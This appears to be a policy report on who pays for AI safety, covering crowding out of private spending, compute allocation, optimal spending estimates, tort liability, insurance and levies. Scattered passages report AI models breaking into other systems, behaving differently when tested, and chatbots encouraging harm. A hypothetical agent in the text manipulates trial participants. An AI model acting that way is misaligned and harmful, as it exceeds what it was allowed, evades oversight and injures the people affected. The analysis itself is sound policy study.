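Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, found a more general version of this result for people who each give money towards a single public good. If someone takes £10 from one contributor and hands it to another, the first gives £10 less, the second gives £10 more, and the total doesn't change. This holds even if one of them is far more generous than the other.

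The proof adds up everyone's budgets. Each person's private spending depends on prices and on the total amount of the public good. Total private spending plus the cost of the public good must equal total income. This gives one equation for the amount of the public good, in which incomes appear only as a sum, so the amount doesn't depend on how income is divided among people.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended the theorem in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986) and studied how far government spending on a public good displaces private giving. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (2020), a review of the work that followed, that the result holds only if everyone who gains or loses money already contributes and keeps contributing. If a transfer involves someone who gave nothing before, or makes someone stop giving, the total given can change.

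A donor who pays for a developer's tests is in effect giving the developer money. In Warr's model, people usually want a bit more of everything when they get richer, including the public good, so a gift from someone who has never given before would normally raise the total somewhat. But the developer in the illustration values a dollar of profit the same however rich it is, so it offsets the gift completely, even if the donor has never given before. A real company whose staff care about safety might keep some of the gift in the safety budget.

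Warr also warns that the theorem doesn't extend directly to several separate public goods. This matters for AI because a donor and a developer may be paying for different kinds of safety work. If a foundation funds hospital cyber defence and a company tests its own chatbot, neither has much reason to cut its budget because of the other.

*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested the theorem in a laboratory by unexpectedly moving income between members of a group. As Warr predicted, the group's total contribution didn't change, though individuals adjusted their contributions by less than the theory predicted. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to, or more than one for one. The complete offset in the table is therefore one of several possible outcomes.

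### The same offset in an AI market

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds a similar offset between companies that sell AI and companies that use it. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. The chatbot lowers a firm's costs but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The firms, not the provider, bear the cost of these accidents.

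The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, which helps every firm. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the price of access, decides how much extra safety training to buy for itself, and finally competes for customers. The provider gains from a safer model only because the firms will pay more for it.

Each firm has a target level of safety and buys whatever the provider hasn't supplied. When the provider supplies more, the firms cut their own spending, so the total stays at their target until that spending reaches zero. The provider's spending has much the same effect as the gift in the illustration. With many firms, the provider may do best by supplying so much that the firms stop spending entirely.

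Competition generally pushes the firms' safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider, however, may spend too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value its work creates. The firms would jointly be willing to pay for more, but they don't reach a deal because each negotiates separately.

The effect of a subsidy therefore depends on which company receives it and whether the firms are still buying their own safety training. While they are, a subsidy to the firms raises total safety, but a subsidy to the provider mostly lets the firms cut back. Once they have stopped, only a subsidy to the provider helps. Minimum safety standards never reduce total safety in Tsoy's model, though very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market or persuade firms not to use the model.

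Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk and studies smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Tsoy also assumes identical firms and perfect enforcement. The model is therefore better evidence about chatbots that give bad advice than about AI systems that break into other companies.

### What happened when governments gave to charities

Developers' safety budgets aren't public, so outsiders can't compare a budget before and after a grant. The nearest measurements come from charities that received government money. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) followed more than 8,000 charities and estimated that a $100 government grant reduced other giving by about $75, an effect known as crowding out. Most of the drop occurred because the charities put less effort into fundraising once they had the grant.

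NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* describes a later study of more than 13,000 Canadian charities, which found that each dollar of government grants reduced private donations by close to a dollar overall. The study attributed 64 percent of this drop to weaker fundraising. But people who gave directly, rather than through events such as gala dinners, gave more after a government grant, perhaps because they took the grant as a sign that the charity was good.

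Other reviews are less clear. *Government support and charitable donations* pools earlier studies and finds that about two-thirds of the estimates link higher government support to lower private giving. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* finds little evidence that government spending crowds out gifts of time or money. The evidence may be unclear partly because governments and donors both give more when a need becomes obvious, which would hide any crowding out.

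The AI case differs from these studies, in which a government funds a charity and the people who might cut back are mostly private donors. Here a donor provides the money and a company might cut back. Private donors enjoy giving and want the cause to succeed, whereas a company has shareholders who would like the money. This suggests a developer would offset more of a gift than private donors offset of a government grant. But a developer that has hired a safety team and promised customers that it tests its models can't easily cancel the work when a grant arrives.

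The fundraising result is still useful because it concerns the recipient's behaviour. Charities with a public mission cut back their fundraising when they received outside money, so it would be surprising if companies never cut back their own spending in response to a donation. A grant could also plausibly have the opposite effect, like the extra giving by direct donors in Canada, if it shows that a line of research works and persuades a developer to put its own money into it.

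### When a gift adds to the total

A gift raises total spending by its full amount if it pays for work the developer would never have funded. Suppose others already spend $100 million on shared research, with the same harm curve as before, and the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm that more research could prevent. The developer's first $1 million would prevent about $4 million of harm but save it only about $400,000, so it spends nothing. If a donor gives $60 million, the total rises to $160 million, because the developer has no spending to cut. Much interpretability research and most public defences probably fit this case.

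The research that companies will fund themselves changes over time, though. A technique that no company would have funded in 2023 may be one that every company wants in 2026, because customers now ask about security. A donor who keeps funding it will increasingly be paying for the companies' ordinary work.

A gift can also make the developer's own spending more productive. In the original case, the developer spends 100. If a donor funds a free testing tool that doubles what each dollar the developer spends achieves, the developer minimises x + 10,000/(2x), which gives x = 71. The budget alone is then a misleading measure of the gift's effect, because it falls by 29 while safety rises by 41 percent, as the 71 achieves what 141 would have achieved without the tool.

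The arithmetic is the same for a matching grant. If the donor adds a dollar for each dollar the developer spends, the developer spends 71, the donor spends 71, and the total is 141. The unconditional gift of 60 achieved nothing because the developer received it no matter what it spent. With matching, the developer loses a dollar of the donor's money for every dollar it withholds. Faias and colleagues report a similar result for public goods in general, finding that small matching grants can make all contributors better off if everyone is already contributing. But the objection from the last section still applies, because the donor is paying half the cost of the developer's hazard.

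The smallest gift in the model pays for an investigation instead of safety repairs. Suppose a donor spends $5 million to expose dangers in the developer's product. Customers, insurers and journalists take notice, and the share of the harm that the developer bears rises from 0.25 to 0.36, though the actual increase depends partly on liability law. The developer now wants total safety spending of $120 million (the square root of 0.36 × 40,000, in millions) and pays for all of it. The donor has raised safety spending by $20 million with a twelfth of the earlier $60 million gift.

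An investigation can have the same effect without changing λ, the share of the harm the developer pays for, if the developer learns from it that the harm is larger than it had thought.

A gift can also reduce safety. If a respected charity pays for a developer's tests, the public may blame the developer less when something goes wrong. Suppose λ falls to 0.16 as a result. The developer then wants total spending of only 80, so a gift of 60 reduces its own spending to 20, and the public is less safe than before the gift. This seems most likely when the charity's name appears beside the developer's and nobody outside can see the test results.

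### Incidents that prompt spending

Accidents can also raise λ. OpenAI paused some of its training and began its new monitoring only after its models broke into Hugging Face. One argument against many safety grants starts from incidents like this. In that argument, safety effort has two equilibria, or levels it tends to return to after a disturbance.

In the commercial equilibrium, much as in the model above, companies fund safety work for as long as it is profitable. A grant for something a lab would have done within a few months therefore changes little. The Hugging Face incident made more safety work profitable, so more grants now replace money that companies would have spent.

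The other equilibrium involves awareness of risk. Visible failures alarm companies, governments and the public, who respond with money or laws. If research funded by donations prevents those failures, people are less alarmed and do less in response. By this argument, a donor could fund work that no company would have done and still leave safety no better in the long run.

On this argument, a serious but contained incident would be a useful warning before AI systems could seize control from people, so research that prevents such incidents might even do slight harm. It would be better in that period to fund political advocacy, methods for verifying treaties, and ambitious alignment research that wouldn't affect the warnings much. Once AI could take over, a failure might be final, so strong controls would then be preferable.

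The awareness effect is plausible, but it would cancel the gain completely only if a tiny improvement in safety made people stop worrying altogether. In the illustration, suppose the developer's share of the harm, λ, rises and falls in proportion to the expected harm, starting from 0.25 when the harm is 400. A donor again provides the free tool that doubles the effect of the developer's spending. With λ fixed, effective safety rose from 100 to 141. Now the fall in harm reduces λ to about 0.2, so the developer spends a little less than it would with λ fixed, and effective safety rises to 126. The public keeps more than 60 percent of the gain.

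A lot of safety work makes failures more visible, though the argument also assumes that it mostly makes them less so. Claude's break-ins, for example, came to light because Anthropic searched its own test records. Independent checking in particular produces warnings, often before anyone has been badly hurt. A donor who wants governments to be alarmed can pay for better detection instead of waiting for a disaster.

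Incidents are also unreliable warnings. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A system that behaves well while people are watching might cause no small incidents before a large one. The plan to allow warnings now and tighten controls later also depends on someone knowing when AI systems become able to take over, which could happen sooner than anyone expects.

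A break-in large enough to change a government's mind could also close a hospital, harming patients who never agreed to serve as a warning. A better and more modest lesson is that donors should be wary of paying for repairs that hide a problem from the public while the developer has done nothing about its causes.

### What the developer gives up

In the illustration, x is money, but much of a developer's safety spending is compute taken from other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether that compute should come from serving customers or from capability research. The model starts with a lab that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. With this split, the lab takes 18 months to build AI that surpasses human experts.

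If the compute comes from customers, they get less service now, but better models still arrive on the original dates. If it comes from capability research, better models arrive later. Safety researchers then have longer to learn before each new level of capability, but people also spend longer exposed to existing systems. The delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that the lab will free up when it finishes capability research.

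Whether it is cheaper to take compute from customers or from capability research depends heavily on how compute is used once the lab has finished. In Gan's baseline, taking it from customers is cheaper if they would then receive more than 63.5 percent of all compute. Below that share, taking some from capability research is cheaper. Chips built for training may not be well suited to serving customers, in which case a delay in finishing costs less.

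In the model, a regulator limits how much service customers can lose. Suppose the limit is 11.5 percent of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Moving the compute that would have served them into safety work then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting chance is lower. Most of the extra safety work should come early, because knowledge gained early protects against every later danger. At this limit, also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

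But the baseline may not describe an actual lab. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of a frontier lab that spent no more than 27 percent of its compute budget on serving customers, which left at least 73 percent for everything else. The answer changes when research takes about 64 percent. For a lab like that one, slowing capability research would hurt customers less than cutting their service, even if they later received all the chips that research no longer needed. The case for slowing capability research is also stronger when customers would have to give up more, because each further cut to their service hurts more than the one before.

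The probabilities again come from an assumed scenario. The model has one lab, which faces a limit on delay instead of a competitor, and assumes the danger ends once the lab has finished. The comparison between the two sources is more useful than the exact percentages. It also shows that a donor's money is not always enough. If chips are scarce, someone inside the developer still has to take them from a customer or a research team.

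### How much society should spend

The illustration's best level of spending, 200, came from an invented harm curve. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to estimate the real figure, at least for the danger that AI kills everyone. The calculation starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies put on preventing a death when they write safety rules. The newsletter Platypus Economics explains where such a figure comes from: if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to save one life.

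At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year, provided the spending averts the risk. Jones therefore multiplies the size of the risk, the value of the lives, and how much the risk falls when spending rises. With deliberately low figures for all three, the result is spending of 1.8 percent of GDP.

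The full model assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over a decade, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best level falls to 8.3 percent of GDP. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9 percent.

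Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The right amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs. But it was zero in 33.1 percent, usually because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. Jones gave no weight to future generations in these runs, and doing so would raise the numbers.

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that even at very low estimates of the danger, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. Their calculation compares a risky future with one in which the payments guarantee a good outcome, so it shows what a complete solution would be worth. That could be much more than anyone should spend on research that may fail.

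Jones does allow for failure, but the result depends heavily on how much risk a given amount of safety spending removes, which nobody has measured. The sums are also enormous compared with the present field. One percent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. Anthropic's spending on safety compute, roughly estimated at $356 million for half a year, would have to grow about 400-fold to match that. Researchers probably couldn't use so much money well at short notice.

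A developer's spending on safety needn't all go to research. Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in lost economic activity to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. A developer that delays a profitable model also gives up income to reduce a risk, so that income would count towards its spending on safety.

Platypus Economics reports that Jones is now on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, though he wrote the paper before he moved. His estimates are for society as a whole and don't divide the cost among funders. But he says AI labs' actions have huge effects on other people, which the market almost certainly handles badly. He ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

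## What courts make developers pay for

A successful lawsuit makes a developer pay for more of the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to spend more on safety. But courts mostly act after someone gets hurt, and that person has to prove a lot before the developer pays anything.

### The four parts of a claim

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer on its own, scrambles a clinic's records while doing a job for another customer. A patient receives the wrong drug and spends a month in hospital. She sues the developer for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care.

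She first has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care. Companies generally owe one to people they could foreseeably injure, so she has a fair chance. The clinic would find it harder if it had lost only money, because many American courts don't award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

Next she has to show a breach, meaning that the developer was less careful than a reasonable company would have been. Weil, a law professor, notes that courts look at this narrowly. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A court would probably ask whether the developer ran the usual tests, not whether it should have built such a system at all. On Weil's reading, a developer that follows standard practice will probably escape liability when a criminal uses its model for a scam, even if its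 engineers knew the safeguards were likely to fail.

To prove causation, the third part, the patient has to show that the precaution the developer skipped would have prevented her injury. If the developer never ran the test, nobody knows what it would have found. The developer can also blame the clinic for keeping no backups, or the customer for giving the agent careless instructions.

Finally, she has to prove damage, such as hospital bills and lost wages. The court bases the award on her injuries, so it generally ignores the thousand other clinics where the agent could have done the same thing but didn't.

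She can also sue under product liability, where she has to show that the product was defective because of its design or the lack of a proper warning. In the strict form of the claim, she doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. But she has to persuade the court that an AI system is a product, which OpenAI disputes in current cases.

### When a test is worth its price

American judges often explain breach of duty with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Under Judge Learned Hand's test, skipping a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L.

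Suppose a $2 million test would remove a 1 percent chance of $500 million in harm. The expected harm (P × L) is $5 million, so a reasonable developer would pay for the test. Even a test that caught the problem half the time would prevent $2.5 million in expected harm, which is more than its price.

A developer with only $100 million to lose would go bankrupt if the harm occurred, and the victims would never receive the other $400 million. The test saves this developer 1 percent of $100 million, or $1 million, but costs $2 million. It would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $200 million to lose. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it might owe.

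Weak evidence can have the same effect on a rich company. If victims could prove their case only one time in four, a developer able to pay the full $500 million would expect to pay just $1.25 million, so it would skip the test.

The largest developers have far more than $100 million, but even they could not pay for a large enough harm. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay at most a sixteenth of the cost of a comparable catastrophe.

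Hand's formula also needs a value for P. With a new model, nobody may have one until somebody has done some testing.

### The duty to test

Courts have long expected manufacturers to look for dangers in their products. Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969 and developed asbestosis, a lung disease, and then mesothelioma, a cancer. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his coworkers believed it dissolved in the lungs. The manufacturers never warned them, and none ever tested how its products affected the people who used them.

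In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict against six of these companies. It held each manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert, who at a minimum keeps up with the research. A manufacturer must also test its product, with as much effort as the danger calls for, and may not "rely unquestioningly on others to sound the hue and cry".

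Under that last rule, a developer couldn't excuse itself by saying it had left the testing to a nonprofit. The nonprofit's work might still help the developer in court. If outsiders had already tested the model competently and found nothing, an injured person would struggle to prove that one more test would have prevented the injury.

The judges required warnings only about dangers that a company could reasonably foresee or that scientists could discover at the time, and they accepted that a useful product may carry some risk. Many American courts also treat a failure to test as part of a claim about bad design or a missing warning, not as grounds for a lawsuit on its own.

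A company can also miss a danger despite testing. In 1945 researchers examined insulation workers in Navy shipyards, found three cases of asbestosis and described the work as relatively safe. But 95 percent of the workers had been in the trade less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years to appear. A developer that tested its agent only on short tasks could make a similar mistake.

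The Borel verdict was $79,436, and the six companies owed what remained after earlier settlements. Many more workers then sued. Johns-Manville, one of the six, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of asbestos claims, so even when courts enforce a duty, victims can end up competing for a company's remaining assets.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) argues that the law often discourages the testing it is supposed to require. When she wrote, no toxicity research existed for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce. A person with cancer who sues a chemical company has to produce scientific evidence that the chemical can cause her disease. If the company has done no research, she rarely has any such evidence, and her claim fails. If the company does the research and finds a danger, she can use the findings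 as evidence against it.

Wagner separates questions that science can't answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. Researchers can't ethically feed a suspected poison to people, so some doubt remains about whether a result in mice applies to humans. But a company could easily afford a basic laboratory test on bacteria, which cost $2,000 to $4,000 per chemical at the time. Testing every untested chemical this way would have cost the industry a little over $100 million.

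She proposes that courts shift the burden of proof when a company skips minimal testing. The injured person would have to show foreseeable exposure to the product and a serious illness that it might have caused. The company would then have to prove that its product was harmless or couldn't have caused the illness. A company that had done comprehensive tests and found its product safe would be immune from the suit.

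Margaret Berger, another law professor, went further the same year in *Eliminating General Causation*. She proposed treating the failure to do adequate research, or to warn people of the results, as a wrong in itself. Anyone exposed to the product who had a relevant injury could recover damages unless the company proved that something else caused it. She would also make managers, directors and shareholders personally liable without limit.

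Critics accept that the problem is real but doubt that courts can solve it. In *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts* (1998), Pierce imagines a dying man who drank a cup of coffee and a glass of orange juice every morning. Both drinks contain natural chemicals that cause cancer in rodents, and by one measure both are more than ten times as hazardous as a pesticide that caused a public scare. Pierce argues that under either proposal, the sellers would have to convince a court that they had tested enough. But a test could cost less than $10,000 or, for a new drug, an average of $231 million. Courts have also found that even the tests the US drug regulator requires are inadequate.

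Berger and Aaron Twerski later developed a narrower idea, that patients who couldn't prove a drug had injured them could still recover damages for losing the chance to make an informed choice. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons from 'An American Tragedy'*, Bernstein (2005) criticises this idea by applying it to Bendectin, a morning sickness drug. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits, although research did not show that it caused birth defects.

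Pierce's objection is at least as strong for AI. Wagner answered it with a checklist of required tests, and toxicologists had a cheap, standard test to put on the list. But a general-purpose model has countless uses, so a lawyer can always name one more test the developer might have run.

The causation problem is often smaller with AI, however, because a chatbot leaves a transcript, whereas a cancer that appears thirty years after exposure can't easily be traced to its source. The ignorance problem is more likely to arise inside the company, when it decides what to test and which records to search. When Anthropic searched its test records and found Claude's break-ins, it produced evidence that the victims could use against it, and a developer more worried about that risk might not have searched.

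Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that liability should force companies to investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", in which the company has to pay for the missing research. DuPont agreed to something similar in a 2005 settlement over a chemical in the drinking water of Ohio and West Virginia. It paid for a study of the residents by independent epidemiologists, who found probable links with six diseases. An AI developer could likewise pay for independent checking without controlling the findings.

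### When outsiders find the danger

Much of the research in Borel's case came from people the manufacturers hadn't hired. The US Public Health Service documented the risk in asbestos textile factories in 1938. In 1965 I.J. Selikoff and his colleagues reported on 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union, almost half of whom had signs of asbestosis. Borel's lawyers used studies like these to argue that the companies knew or should have known of the danger.

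A donor's grant can raise the standard for AI developers in the same way. Suppose a foundation pays a university team to study agents, and the team shows that a common type deletes files when it runs out of storage. Before the study, a developer could claim that nobody would have expected this. Afterwards, a court could expect the developer's experts to have read the study. If victims can now prove their case three times in four instead of one in four, a developer with $500 million at stake expects to pay $3.75 million instead of $1.25 million, so the $2 million test is worth buying. The donor's funding of shared research has led the developer to spend more on its own hazard remediation, which is the opposite of crowding out.

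The effect depends on whether the team publishes its results. If the team gives them only to the developer and promises confidentiality, the developer may fix the fault, but victims might never learn about the study unless a court orders the developer to hand it over. A developer that worries about lawsuits also has a reason to refuse outside researchers the access they need.

### Whether a funder can get the money back

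If a charity pays the injured patient's $40,000 hospital bill, the developer still owes her the $40,000 under the collateral source rule, an old rule in American courts. The rationale is that a gift to the victim shouldn't benefit whoever injured her. Many states have since weakened the rule.

The rule matches the moral argument that a gift doesn't settle the developer's debt, but it does little for funders of safety research. The developer pays the patient, and the charity gets nothing unless the patient repays it or a separate agreement entitles it to repayment. If a donor pays for a test that prevents the injury, the developer owes no damages at all.

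The law of restitution sometimes lets a person who performs someone else's duty recover the cost. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, describes the conditions in its *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011). A person who performs another's duty to the public without being asked may have a claim if public health or safety urgently requires it. She generally has no claim if she meant to make a gift.

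Most claims to recover AI safety grants from developers would fail for several reasons. The developer must have had a legal duty to do the work, and no law required any company to fund EleutherAI's interpretability research. Grants are also usually gifts, and it is hard to argue that a three-year research project was a response to an emergency. A donor would have a better case if a model was already damaging hospital systems, the developer refused to investigate, and the donor paid for urgent tests after telling the developer to expect a bill.

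Superfund, the 1980 US statute on contaminated land, gives outsiders a much stronger claim. It makes a site's owners and operators, among others, liable for the clean-up without proof of carelessness. Anyone else who pays necessary costs can recover them from the responsible parties if the work is consistent with a national plan. If the factory with the solvent tanks were in Ohio and its tanks leaked, the neighbour might recover what she spent on testing the stream. In *Key Tronic Corp. v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court allowed a company to recover the cost of tracking down other polluters, but not its legal fees for the lawsuit.

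Superfund also raises money for some research. Wagner notes that responsible parties help fund the federal agency that assesses health risks at contaminated sites, but that the agency's work on a site doesn't show whether anyone has studied the long-term hazards of the chemicals there.

Neither American nor EU law gives a funder of AI safety research a comparable claim. To create one, a legislature would have to decide which developers were responsible, which costs counted and what standard the work had to meet. These decisions would be fairly easy for independent checking, which involves one model and one invoice, but much harder for shared research. For now, a donor who wants repayment needs a contract with the developer before the work begins.

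### The cases against chatbot makers

The first important AI ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas in the conversations, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's early view.

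Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. In *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, they claim strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Bloomberg's Rachel Metz quotes the family's lawyer as saying OpenAI blamed Adam for breaking its terms of use.

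The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, have taken the copyright argument further. Wan died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medication, allegedly with ChatGPT's encouragement. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Those rules firmly limit reproducing copyrighted text but give less force to the guidance on medical advice. The parents say this proves that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued.

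If that argument succeeds, developers could benefit from publishing less. Wagner called the same problem in chemicals a penalty for knowledge. But a court could also use the published rules to decide what a careful company would have done, as the judges in Borel used the medical literature.

The Raine case is now one of twelve cases against OpenAI that a California court coordinated in February, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), doesn't decide whether ChatGPT was defective. In another procedural ruling, in April, a federal judge refused to pause a suit by the estate of a man who had killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the judge doubted whether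 a related state case would resolve all the issues.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI faces suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company denies ChatGPT is a product and argues that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

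On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and they resemble claims that Meta had settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits the same week as the state suits.

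Some safeguards came soon after the lawsuits. OpenAI published a list of planned improvements on the day the Raines sued. According to Metz, it later gave parents controls over how teenagers use ChatGPT and alerts if it determines that a teenager may be in distress. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. The lawsuits probably helped bring about these changes, but both companies also faced bad publicity and worried legislators, so it's unclear from the timing alone how much.

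A court can also order a precaution directly. In April 2026 a California judge required OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The account holder's former girlfriend requested the order because she feared he would use ChatGPT to plan threats.

All these safeguards are hazard remediation, and the developer pays for them itself. None of these cases has yet made a developer pay for shared research or public defences, and a family suing over a child's death has no particular reason to ask for grants for interpretability research.

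### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, a classification that OpenAI disputes in Florida. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness.

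Two of its rules reduce the advantage of keeping quiet. Once someone presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The company may then try to prove otherwise.

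A company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. Since the test covers everyone's knowledge, a donor-funded study could defeat the defence even if the developer had never read it. If the developer still controls the product through updates, later discoveries also count.

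The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and personal data files. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital that loses millions in a cyberattack can't, but a patient injured as a result might be able to.

### Harm beyond what a company can pay

Weil wants American courts to treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. The developer would then pay for foreseeable harm from that danger, however careful it had been. In the Hand example, it would owe the $500 million even if it had followed every standard practice, so it would have a reason to look for precautions that are not yet standard.

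Strict liability doesn't deter a company from risking harm it couldn't pay for, so Weil proposes adding punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. A court would make the company compensate them and also pay punitive damages for the much larger catastrophe that a similar fault could have caused.

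The main objection is that near misses may be too rare, as Weil acknowledges. If a developer can pay $10 billion and 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can make it bear the cost of a catastrophe of up to $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit is $100 billion.

The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. For a near miss that caused $10 million of harm, that suggests a limit of less than $100 million, however bad the catastrophe could have been.

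If the developer responsible for an accident couldn't pay all the damages, Friedman would have the other frontier developers cover the rest. Each would owe a share based on its own riskiness, which a formula might estimate from inputs such as compute and revenue. American banks already pay for deposit insurance on a similar basis. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another and share safety methods, because a rival's accident could cost them money. This is one of the few liability proposals that would give companies a direct reason to fund shared research.

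Under this arrangement, a careful developer could owe billions for an accident it had no power to prevent. Rivals are unlikely to open their laboratories to each other, and competition law may restrict what they can agree to. If shares were based on compute and revenue, a large, careful company would also pay more than a small, reckless one. A catastrophe on the scale of Covid-19 might still bankrupt all the developers.

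Compulsory insurance would collect some of the money in advance. If the developer with $100 million had to insure against the full $500 million, an insurer that could verify the $2 million test might reduce the premium by up to $5 million if the developer ran it, enough to cover the test's cost. But if the insurer charged the same premium either way, the developer would save nothing by testing. It would also have even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because its own $100 million would now be insured, an effect economists call moral hazard.

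Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's checks outweigh moral hazard. Some insurers have audited their customers and funded safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to hide information. Trout therefore favours an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that the major developers own together, and that stops any developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

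An insurer with every major developer as a customer would have good reason to pay for shared research, since a method that made all their models safer would reduce its own losses. Premiums would be hard to set, because insurers normally base them on past claims and there have been no AI catastrophes. The developers would also own the company that set their premiums.

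## Required tests, audits and levies

Courts usually make developers pay only after someone gets hurt. A government can make them pay earlier, either by ordering each developer to pay for particular work, such as a test or an audit, or by collecting a levy from all of them and letting an independent body decide how to spend it.

Suppose five developers must each spend $5 million a year. If the law requires them to spend it on tests, each will arrange the tests of its own model. If the government collects the $25 million instead, an independent body could spend $15 million on tests and $10 million on interpretability research or hospital defences, which none of the developers would have funded alone.

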